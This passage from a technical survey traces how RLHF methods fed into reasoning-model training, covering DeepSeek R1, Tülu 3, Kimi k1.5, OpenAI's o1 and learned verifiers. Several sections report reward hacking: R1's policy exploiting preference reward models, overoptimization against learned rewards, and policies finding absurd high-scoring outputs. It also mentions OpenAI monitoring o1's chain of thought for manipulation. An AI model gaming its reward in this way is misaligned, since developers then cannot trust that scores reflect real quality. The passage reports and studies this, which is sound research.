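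For stage 3, the team sampled solutions from the stage 2 model and kept about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, some of them reused from V3's SFT data. It then fine-tuned the V3 base model, rather than the stage 2 model, on all of these examples, so what the stage 2 model had learned carried over only through its written solutions.

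DeepSeek brought back preference reward models in stage 4, but used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure led the policy to exploit them. Over the stage, the ArenaHard score rose by almost 17 points and the AIME score by less than two. The Codeforces rating rose by 283, but the reward included checks on code throughout the stage, so this gain doesn't show that preference training improved programming.

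At this stage, the "human preferences" came largely from V3, which took the place of the hired labelers in a setup that closely resembles InstructGPT's. To train the helpfulness model, the team had V3 choose the better answer in each pair four times, shuffling which answer came first. They kept only the pairs with a clear difference, which left 66,000. The team trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response.

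R1-Zero also scored higher than the finished R1 on six of the paper's tests. The largest gaps were on a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%) and a Chinese mathematics competition (88.1% against 78.8%). R1 was much better at programming. R1's later training stages were not needed for reasoning at this level, and they seem to have lowered performance slightly on some problems.

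### DeepSeek's training system and its cost

The supplement to the latest version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training system with four modules. The first generates answers with vLLM. The second runs the reference model and, if there is one, a reward model on those answers. The third checks them by executing code, matching answers and inspecting the format. The fourth updates the policy and can load a critic. It supports GRPO, PPO and DPO (a preference method without reinforcement learning).

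DeepSeek's training system supported both a reward model and a critic, although R1-Zero needed neither. That suggests DeepSeek ran its reasoning experiments on general post-training software, much as users of OpenRLHF and veRL did. Running programs to check answers is slow, so DeepSeek ran the checking module in the background while the GPUs continued with other answers.

The checks also needed data. DeepSeek had no test cases for some programming problems because the contest sites keep them private, so the team used an earlier model, V2.5, to write programs that generate test inputs. The team discarded any test case that known correct solutions failed, then selected cases that caught known incorrect ones. RLHF has no equivalent step, because a reward model needs only a prompt and people's preference judgments.

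Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 GPUs and produced about 5.3 million answers. The later reinforcement learning for R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs. Including the creation of the SFT data, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier experiments and the training of the base model, V3, which took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. The stage that turned V3 into a reasoning model therefore used roughly 5% as much GPU time as training V3 did.

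### Tülu 3 and the RLHF trainer

Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute explicitly reused methods from RLHF. They kept the RLHF objective and PPO for their verification rewards, followed a published list of RLHF implementation details, assigned GPUs the way OpenRLHF does, and took asynchronous training from Noukhovitch's work on chatbots.

By then, the Tülu 3 team had stopped using PPO, the algorithm that made RLHF famous, to train on preferences, and the final recipe uses it only for RLVR. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model or any sampling during training. In the team's comparison, PPO did slightly worse than DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. The team did little tuning and says that PPO might have improved with more.

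Tülu 3 also reused the reward model, as the starting point for the critic. InstructGPT's developers had done the same, because an untrained critic predicts rewards badly and a reward model can already score an answer. Lambert and colleagues compared starting the critic from a general reward model with starting it from the DPO model, training on GSM8K. Starting from the reward model gave the best GSM8K score and higher averages across their other tests.

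Here a trained component, not just a formula, passed from preference learning to RLVR. This may not prove much, because the comparison covers only one task and one family of models, and GRPO removes the critic altogether. GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train that reward model, so the human feedback was again indirect.

The team also tried adding the reward model's score to the verification reward. This worked worse on GSM8K than the verification reward alone and made the averages on other tests noisier. A reward model could help predict a check's result even if adding its score to that result makes a worse reward.

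Another experiment compared RLVR runs that started from the SFT model with runs that started from the DPO model. Both reached the same reward on training problems, but the runs from the SFT model drifted further from their starting point, and starting from the stronger model usually gave better results on test problems. Preference training before RLVR looks useful here but not necessary.

The gains from the RLVR stage were modest, except at the largest size, which the team added in January 2025.

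| Model | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 42.0 → 43.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| 70 billion | 62.3 → 63.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 76.0 |
| 405 billion | 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

At 405 billion parameters, DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of the later gain made up for that loss. Training against the checks also made some results worse. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4 on GSM8K but declined elsewhere, and the safety score of the version the team released fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Over-optimization can happen even when the reward is a correct check, if the check covers only part of what the developers want.

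Tülu 3 shows that an RLHF trainer can use a verification function with very few changes, but not that such a trainer produces a reasoning model. The model's answers were at most 2,048 tokens long, and no long chains of thought emerged. The largest run used about 11,800 GPU-hours, roughly a ninth of what R1-Zero used.

### Kimi k1.5 and a different update rule

Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1, and the two models scored about the same. *Scaling RL with LLMs*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, lists Kimi k1.5 at 77.5 on AIME and 96.2 on a 500-problem selection from MATH, while R1 scored 79.8 and 97.3. The abstract of *Kimi k1.5* describes the method as simple, with no tree search, value functions (critics) or process reward models. Both companies thus got these results without a critic, and Moonshot did not use GRPO.

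Moonshot's update rule is a variant of mirror descent, an optimization method from the 1980s that theorists had later adapted to reinforcement learning. It works in rounds. In each round the team looks for the policy that maximizes the reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy at the start of that round. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

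$$\tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \tau \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor. Training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides. The term $\tau \log Z$ is hard to compute, so Moonshot replaced it with $\bar r$, the average reward of the $k$ answers sampled for the same question. The update then follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

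The first term is REINFORCE with a group baseline. If one of four answers is correct, it gets a weight of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, which are GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation. The second term pulls an answer's probability back towards its value at the start of the round, and there is no clipping. DPO, introduced in 2023 to learn from preferences, is derived from the same exact solution, which is older than both methods.

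Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot gave the model a light round of SFT on a small set of long solutions. *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025), a Chinese translation of the report, describes how prompts were used to elicit planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration in these solutions. These behaviours are close to the habits that Gandhi and colleagues found decisive in small models. R1-Zero was trained without such a warm-up, so the warm-up was at most a convenience for a base model as strong as V3.

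Moonshot was stricter than DeepSeek about which questions counted as checkable. It left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because a model can get them right through bad reasoning. It also asked a model to guess each answer without any working, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. Random guessing would get a four-option question right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. DeepSeek trained R1 on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Both models turned out well, so neither policy can have been essential.

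Moonshot allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens, so its infrastructure had to keep long answers from holding up everything else, a problem RLHF teams had hardly faced. It used partial rollouts, which give each answer a fixed budget of tokens per round. If an answer is unfinished when the budget runs out, the system stores it and continues it in the next round without regenerating the earlier part. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, for instance, an answer of 100,000 would take four rounds. Otherwise, Moonshot combined familiar tools, running Megatron for training and vLLM for generation on the same GPUs.

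Kimi k1.5's learned scorers are its closest link to RLHF. Matching mathematical answers is hard because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as $a^2 - 4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. Moonshot first built a scorer modelled on InstructGPT's reward model, with about 800,000 training examples. It then trained a second one, on a similar number of examples, that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In spot checks the first was right about 84% of the time and the second 98.5%, and Moonshot used the second. Both scorers were given the reference answer, so they judged correctness rather than preference.

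For ordinary tasks such as writing, Kimi k1.5's annotators ranked several answers from an early model and improved the best one, which became an SFT example. The published recipe has no separate stage of reinforcement learning on human preferences. A second round of reinforcement learning trained the model to answer more briefly. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, it shortened answers by about 20% on AIME and 10% on the MATH problems. The same article describes earlier reinforcement learning on language models as confined to human preferences. That overlooks the translation, database and code systems of 2015 to 2023, but it fairly describes what most people in the industry had seen.

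### Mixed rewards since R1

DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it merged reasoning, tool use and human preferences into one stage of reinforcement learning, still with GRPO. DeepSeek said it did this because models trained in successive stages tend to forget what they learned earlier. Rules scored the reasoning and tool-use tasks. For general requests, a language model judged each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, which is quite different from scoring answers with a network fitted to pairwise choices.

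Other developers have kept the stages apart. Zhipu trained GLM-5, from February 2026, with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for tool use, then for general behavior. To limit forgetting, Zhipu had the model learn again from its own earlier versions. A third approach to the same problem is the 2026 pattern that Lambert and Timbers describe, in which laboratories train separate specialist models and merge them.

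Some leading recipes use both kinds of reward in one stage, but there is no standard arrangement. All of these arrangements aim to keep a model's other abilities intact. InstructGPT's developers had mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage for the same reason, after preference training lowered scores on standard tests.

### What each team inherited, adapted and built

| Part | DeepSeek (R1-Zero and R1) | Tülu 3 | Kimi k1.5 |
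|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | adapted from PPO in 2024 | inherited | built from mirror descent |
| KL penalty | adapted: very weak, moving reference | inherited | adapted: squared, new reference each round |
| Critic | dropped | inherited, starting from a reward model | dropped |
| Reward for mathematics | built: rules | built: rules | built: a reasoning judge, after a trial of InstructGPT's design |
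| Preference learning | inherited, in R1's last 400 steps | inherited as DPO, before RLVR | human rankings for SFT data only |
| Software | own system, with room for a reward model and critic | adapted from RLHF projects | built on Megatron and vLLM |
| Test cases and filters | built | mostly existing datasets | built |

Of these three recipes, the ones that produced stronger reasoning reused less of the RLHF machinery. Tülu 3 kept nearly all of it and gained a few points. The two recipes that produced long reasoning changed or discarded most of the parts specific to RLHF, and the new parts they had to build were mainly for the reward and for handling long answers. This pattern is suggestive, but there are only three recipes, and they also differ in base model, budget and purpose. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues wanted a good general assistant and never tried to train for very long answers.

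R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME without a critic, a preference-trained reward model or a round of SFT, so none of these can be a requirement for that level of performance. The recipes are much less informative about timing. DeepSeek had run GRPO on preferences and reasoning for most of a year before it published R1, and some of what its engineers knew about keeping a large run stable must have come from that work. Papers rarely record this kind of influence. As Li and Chen point out, they present the final idea and leave out most of the failed attempts and the reasons for each change. The three recipes don't show what these teams would have done without the tools they already had.

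## What is known of OpenAI's path to o1

OpenAI had more RLHF experience than any other company when it built o1, but it has never published how it trained the model. Outsiders have a few paragraphs of official description, a long list of credits, and interviews with people who worked there.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's announcement of o1 described the training as large-scale reinforcement learning that makes efficient use of data, and said little else about it. The system card, a safety document for the same models, is no more specific. OpenAI did not name the algorithm, the reward, the starting model or the software. It had been just as brief about GPT-4, the previous generation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that the model had gone through RLHF but withheld the details, citing competition and safety.

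The main scientific result in the o1 announcement is a pair of graphs. One plots accuracy on the AIME exam against the computation used in training, the other against the computation used in answering. Both show computation on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy climbs fairly steadily in both, so each doubling of computation brought a roughly similar gain. OpenAI put no figures on the computation axes, so nobody outside the company can work out the size of the run. The company later reported in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that the trend had continued through another tenfold increase in training computation.

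On AIME, o1-preview solved 45% of the problems and the full o1 solved 74%. The other main scores moved in the same direction.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1258 | 1673 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

The announcement mentions a learned scoring function, which bears on what o1 took from human-feedback training. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers to each AIME problem and used this function to pick one, accuracy was 93%, compared with 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers. OpenAI therefore had a network that could recognize good solutions, but it didn't explain how it had trained that network or whether o1 had learned from its scores.

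OpenAI wanted to monitor o1's chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and wrote that it therefore could not train user preferences onto it. If o1 had preference training, OpenAI presumably applied it to the final answers, much as DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only R1's summaries. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some writing tasks, which is roughly what one would expect if the gains came from training on checkable problems.

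Outside analysts have had to infer a lot from these few sentences. *o1 a technical primer*, for example, concludes that o1 runs no separate search program and learned to search within its own chain of thought. That conclusion is consistent with R1, which appeared later, but it remains an inference about o1.

### The names in the credits

OpenAI credits more than 200 people with work on o1 and sorts them by role. It lists 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders for the reasoning research, with Jerry Tworek in overall charge. Five earlier OpenAI papers show what some of these people had worked on before.

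Three of the papers are about human feedback: InstructGPT, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), and *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The other two trained networks to judge solutions to math problems: *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023).

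| Paper | Authors | In o1's credits | Foundational contributors or research leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2020 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematics verifiers, 2021 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Mathematics verifiers, 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Counting each person once, 7 of the 38 people who wrote the human-feedback papers worked on o1, compared with 10 of the 19 who wrote the mathematics papers. The two InstructGPT authors in the o1 credits, Chong Zhang and Sandhini Agarwal, both had safety roles.

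Few people from the human-feedback papers worked on o1, partly because some had left OpenAI. Paul Christiano and Amanda Askell had left by the time the InstructGPT paper came out, and Jan Leike and John Schulman left for Anthropic in the months before o1-preview's release. Comparing WebGPT with the first mathematics paper is fairer, because they appeared within two months of each other in late 2021. Still, only 4 of WebGPT's 18 authors worked on o1, compared with 7 of the mathematics paper's 12.

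The two groups of people overlapped, however. Half the people who wrote the 2021 mathematics paper also wrote WebGPT, including Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, both foundational contributors to o1. Schulman, PPO's lead author, co-wrote all of the five papers except the one on summarization.

GPT-4's credits, published in March 2023, show a much closer connection. They list 23 core contributors to "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", the group responsible for GPT-4's RLHF, and 13 of them also appear in o1's credits. Shengjia Zhao, who led the work on GPT-4's reward model, became a foundational contributor to o1. Tworek had led the group's work on code.

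The same credits divide the group's work into smaller tasks, and they show that the people who moved from GPT-4's reinforcement learning to o1 came more from the work on code than from the original work on preferences. OpenAI credits 14 people with the foundational work on RLHF and InstructGPT. Three of them appear in o1's credits, all in safety or testing. Of the 17 people credited with GPT-4's ability to write code, 11 went on to o1's reasoning research, three of them as foundational contributors.

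Shared staff can carry know-how from one project to the next, and Zhao and Tworek probably remembered what they learned on GPT-4. But a list of names can't show which techniques they reused, and people who work at the same company for several years will share many credits anyway.

### When the reasoning work began

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the earliest date for this work. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalls that after training GPT-3 in 2020, the company began experimenting with giving models more computation when they answer. He says it started seriously developing the idea of reasoning in 2021, "after the Anthropic people left".

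By that date OpenAI had trained models on human preferences, but InstructGPT came a year later and ChatGPT nearly two years later. The people who left to found Anthropic included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2019 preference-training paper with Ziegler. OpenAI lost some of the people who started its human-feedback work at about the time it began working on reasoning.

McGrew also says that pretraining and reasoning make a model more intelligent, while post-training gives it a personality, which takes a lot of human judgment. RLHF falls mostly under post-training in this scheme. But he was speaking in 2025, when reasoning had become a field of its own, and the teams may not have distinguished the two kinds of work so clearly in 2021.

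Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, and showed some of his first slides at an OpenAI event in October 2024. One showed a problem in which a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms. When he asked it to think first, it worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 322.

Prompting of this kind was unreliable and could not keep a model thinking for long. Imitation did not help much either, because people seldom write down their inner monologue. According to Parascandolo, many people hoped to get the model to develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI eventually managed with o1. He started from a limit of pretrained models, which he could have recognized without any experience of preference training.

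### Mathematics, games and robots

Hunter Lightman, lead author of the 2023 mathematics paper, spent most of his first two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says that his colleagues built several custom systems for this, and that a model trained with the method behind o1 then scored higher on mathematics than any of them, after various fixes. Its chains of thought were also different. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another path. Lightman had not expected this from a model that predicts one token at a time.

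Lightman doesn't identify the bespoke systems, but his published work from those years was on learned verifiers. If he means those, o1 both continued the mathematics work and surpassed it, and the overlap in the credits is better evidence of continuity in the people than in the method.

Noam Brown came to OpenAI in 2023 after building poker-playing systems, and he places o1 in the tradition of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds on each move and played noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move immediately. Its search procedure suited Go but did not work for poker. Brown wanted a way for AI systems to think longer that would work in any domain, and he regards o1 as the first very general one.

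He also describes a period of disillusionment with deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) after GPT-3 succeeded without it. RLHF doesn't fit easily into this account, since OpenAI was running PPO on GPT-3 during those same years. Brown seems to be thinking of systems that learn to solve hard problems, and someone interested in those could easily see InstructGPT as a different kind of project.

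At least five of o1's seven research leaders had worked on games or robots. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor helped build OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Tworek and Wojciech Zaremba worked on a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, as did McGrew and Ilge Akkaya, one of the foundational contributors. According to OpenAI, Łukasz Kaiser worked on reinforcement learning for Atari games before he came to reasoning models.

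OpenAI therefore had years of experience with large-scale reinforcement learning from work that did not use human feedback. RLHF drew on some of the same experience. OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five and the robot hand as well as InstructGPT.

### Schulman, Tworek and Nair

Schulman spoke to Patel in May 2024, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, while he was still at OpenAI and o1 was still secret. He said instruction following was the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort in 2022, because those were the models it sold. The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the whole stack built for that effort. The word "flagship" implies that there were other efforts, but he doesn't describe them. Asked how models would learn to reason, he expected the best results from combining more computation when answering with practice during training, which is close to what OpenAI announced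 four months later.

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on the project that became o1, known inside the company as Q-Star and then Strawberry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. The description of his MAD Podcast interview, *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), presents both pretraining and reinforcement learning as essential to modern reasoning models, and mentions RLHF together with reinforcement learning. The description is too general to establish what o1 took from earlier projects.

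Ashvin Nair gives a more useful account of how the teams were organized. He joined the code team in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and later became a core contributor to o1. In Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning* (2025), he calls the code team a sister team to the one that made ChatGPT. His colleagues were teaching models to use tools and solve competition programming problems. GPT-4's credits list Nair under both code and the group's main training runs, so at least one future o1 researcher had worked directly on GPT-4's reinforcement learning.

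Daniel Selsam, another foundational contributor, led a team working on agents. Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, a reposted news article, reports that the team's work also became part of the larger o1 project.

### The missing evidence about code

OpenAI does not appear to have said which software it used to train o1 to reason. Jiayi Weng, an engineer who joined Schulman's reinforcement learning team in July 2022, has come closest to doing so.

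In WhynotTV Podcast's *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure* (2026), Weng recalls getting a first version of PPO to run with GPT-4 around September 2022. He describes himself as the builder of the software OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning in post-training, and credits this with putting his name on so many of the company's releases. That generation of the software was more than three years old by the time of the interview, and his team was rebuilding it. It must therefore have existed throughout the final two years of work on o1. (The interview was in Chinese, and the English transcript is an unofficial machine translation, so small differences in wording can't carry much weight.)

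Weng is more specific on his website, where he lists his contribution to o1 and its successors as "post-training infra". His software may have run the training that taught o1 to reason, or only a later stage, such as training on preferences and safety. In the interview he recalls that he and his colleagues tried Strawberry before its release and worried that it would replace them. He sounds more like a user of the model than one of its builders, though he could easily have been both.

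Weng also lists himself as a core author of the infrastructure for reinforcement fine-tuning, a service OpenAI announced in December 2024 that lets customers train its reasoning models using their own automatic graders. So the same engineer wrote software for GPT-4's RLHF and for training reasoning models on checkable rewards. This makes it quite likely that the two systems shared code by the end of 2024, but they could have had a common origin or been merged after o1 was working.

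A recent OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, points the same way. It states that one post-training team does the reinforcement learning for the agentic models the company ships, "from o1 to 5.5". The team decides what goes into the final run and keeps the run going. The advertisement describes how OpenAI now prepares models for release, but the research that produced the first version of o1 could have happened elsewhere in the company.

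Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher at OpenAI, regards RLHF and RLVR as the same kind of algorithm, which supports the view that they share machinery. In Latent Space's *State of Post-Training: From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), he says the real difference is in the data, in particular how far a developer can trust the reward. He also explains that the software is hard to run because every kind of task may need its own grading setup. RLHF mostly did not need separate setups because it used one reward model for almost everything.

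### One continuous practice or a separate project

On one reading, OpenAI had a single reinforcement learning practice that began with games and robots, moved to human preferences when language models arrived, and then moved to reasoning. Most of this work used PPO and involved several of the same people. Schulman's team was involved in WebGPT, InstructGPT, the mathematics papers and GPT-4. OpenAI had probably been running reinforcement learning on GPT-4 for at least a year when the method behind o1 began to work. There is no published date for when Lightman became convinced, but Brown remembers becoming convinced at about the same time, so it was probably after Brown joined in 2023.

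On the other reading, o1 was a separate project that grew out of work on games, mathematics and code. McGrew dates the project to before InstructGPT and treats it as a different kind of work. Parascandolo began with the limits of prompting, Brown with poker and Go, and Lightman with mathematics. None of them traces the idea to human feedback. Very few of the people who created RLHF worked on o1's reasoning.

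The first reading is more convincing about people and experience, and the second about where the idea came from. They differ mainly over the software and the working recipe. If the researchers started from the system that trained GPT-4 on preferences, RLHF probably saved them time. If they wrote their own system, or adapted one from pretraining or the games work, o1 could have depended little on RLHF, even though both came from OpenAI and drew on the same earlier work.

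The version history of the code behind the first successful o1-style run would settle this by showing whether the researchers copied the RLHF trainer, wrote a new one or extended something older, and when. The run's configuration would show whether the starting model had already gone through preference training and whether a reward model scored any of the answers. OpenAI has disclosed such details before. In 2018 it announced that it had trained its robot hand with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and code as OpenAI Five. A similar statement about o1 and GPT-4 would be enough to decide between the two readings.

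## Learned reward models in reasoning training

RLHF research invented only one part of the training formulas, the reward model fitted to human comparisons, and RLVR removes it. But OpenAI and DeepSeek both trained networks to score solutions to mathematics problems before they built reasoning models, and these networks closely resemble reward models. Whether they derive from RLHF depends on what they learned to predict, who supplied the labels, and whether anyone trained a policy against them.

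### Verifiers for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a dataset they created for this work, and sampled 100 solutions to each problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final number was right, which gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone reading them. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

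With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

The design is close to that of a reward model in RLHF, since both are language models adapted to return a number. The difference lies in the labels. If $y$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the network's raw score, the usual training loss is

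$$\text{loss} = -\,y \log \sigma(r) \;-\; (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

(Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that the choice made little difference.) The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with the gap between two answers' scores in place of $r$. A preference model's scores therefore have no natural zero, whereas a verifier's score of 0 means an even chance of being right. A preference model can rank four wrong solutions, but its scores can't show that all four are wrong.

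The verifier also makes a prediction after every token, so the paper calls it a token-level value function. The critic in PPO plays the same role, so the verifier has a precedent in older reinforcement learning as well as being similar to the reward model in RLHF.

It is hard to tell how much the team borrowed from preference training. The paper cites none of OpenAI's RLHF papers. The closest preference-based work it cites is a 2020 storytelling system that ranked sampled continuations using human workers' choices. But half the team also co-wrote the WebGPT paper, which used a reward model trained on human preferences to pick among sampled answers. OpenAI was therefore using much the same design with correctness labels and preference labels at the same time.

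Cobbe and colleagues also ran into a problem familiar from RLHF. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more samples, up to about 400, and then fell. They attribute the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a wider search eventually finds. Choosing from many samples was enough to expose the verifier's errors, even though no policy had been trained against it.

### Human labels for every step

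Labeling solutions by their final answer gives full credit to those that reach the right answer by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead paid people to mark each line of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. In most of the data, the labelers stopped at the first mistake. The team trained a process reward model, based on GPT-4, on about 800,000 of these labels, which covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

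The model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.10, the score drops to 0.08.

Most solutions contain obvious errors, and labeling them would improve the network little, so the team mainly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current network rated highly. They retrained the network after each of ten rounds of labeling. In a smaller experiment, one label on a solution selected this way improved the network about as much as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

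The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 samples per problem. On questions from exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" is the closest that published reasoning research at OpenAI came to RLHF practice. The project used hired labelers, screening tests, repeated rounds of data collection and a network trained on the results. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, had long worked on human feedback. Lightman and colleagues also note that their use of a large reward model in place of people to train smaller ones resembles an earlier RLHF experiment.

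The labelers judged whether each step was correct and sensible, rather than which of two answers they preferred. The underlying GPT-4 model had not gone through RLHF. The team deliberately left out reinforcement learning and used the scores only to choose among finished solutions.

### Automatic labels for the steps

Step labels from people are expensive, especially on hard problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with a program. To label a step, the program has a model finish the solution from that point eight times and compares each answer with the known one. If three are right, the step gets either a soft label of 3/8 or a hard label of 1, since a hard label of 1 requires only one right answer. The team trained on hard labels because ordinary language-model software could handle them.

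Hard labels can count a wrong step as good, because one right answer among the attempts that continue from it is enough. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one right answer.

*Math-Shepherd* used the scores to train policies, which Lightman's team had not done. It used PPO with a reward after every step. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model that *Math-Shepherd* first fine-tuned on mathematics.

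| Training after fine-tuning | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, one learned score per solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, a learned score per step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

None of the runs compared used the answer check itself as the reward, although the team had the answer to every problem. The comparison therefore can't show that the network was a better reward than the program that labelled its training data.

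Math-Shepherd kept RLHF's learned reward, PPO and KL penalty but used no human feedback. Its lead author, Peiyi Wang, did the work as an intern at DeepSeek. Little more than a year later, Wang and Daya Guo created R1-Zero, which also did without a learned reward model.

### Why a learned reward stops working

The RLHF experiment that Lightman's team mentioned is from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Schulman and Hilton had also worked on the GSM8K verifiers. Studying over-optimization requires knowing an answer's true quality at every stage of training, and asking people that often would cost far too much. The team therefore used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgements, then optimized the policy against those imperfect copies while tracking the gold score.

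The gold score first rises and then falls, even while the copy's score keeps improving. For reinforcement learning the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at a distance of 2.7. At a distance of 7.4 it is back where it started, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the beginning. The second distance is always $e$ times the first. A better reward model moves the peak outwards, but as long as $\beta$ is positive there is a peak.

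Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, which train directly on preferences. This suggests that the problem comes largely from optimizing a policy too far on limited preference data, however the learned preferences are represented.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a widely read post in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. He wrote that RLHF is just barely reinforcement learning, and asked readers to imagine training AlphaGo with it. Labelers would compare pairs of board positions and choose the one they liked better, a network would learn to predict their choices, and the program would be trained to maximize the network's score. The labelers might prefer positions that don't lead to wins.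 Worse, the program would soon find absurd positions that the network happened to score highly. Developers using RLHF have to stop after some hundreds or thousands of updates, whereas AlphaGo could train for as long as its developers liked because its reward was winning the game.

Karpathy still thought RLHF was worth doing, since people can pick the best of several poems more easily than they can write one. He objected to the reward, not the algorithm, and R1's training supports that objection. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against fixed rules for 10,400 steps, and R1 against preference models for only 400.

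### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

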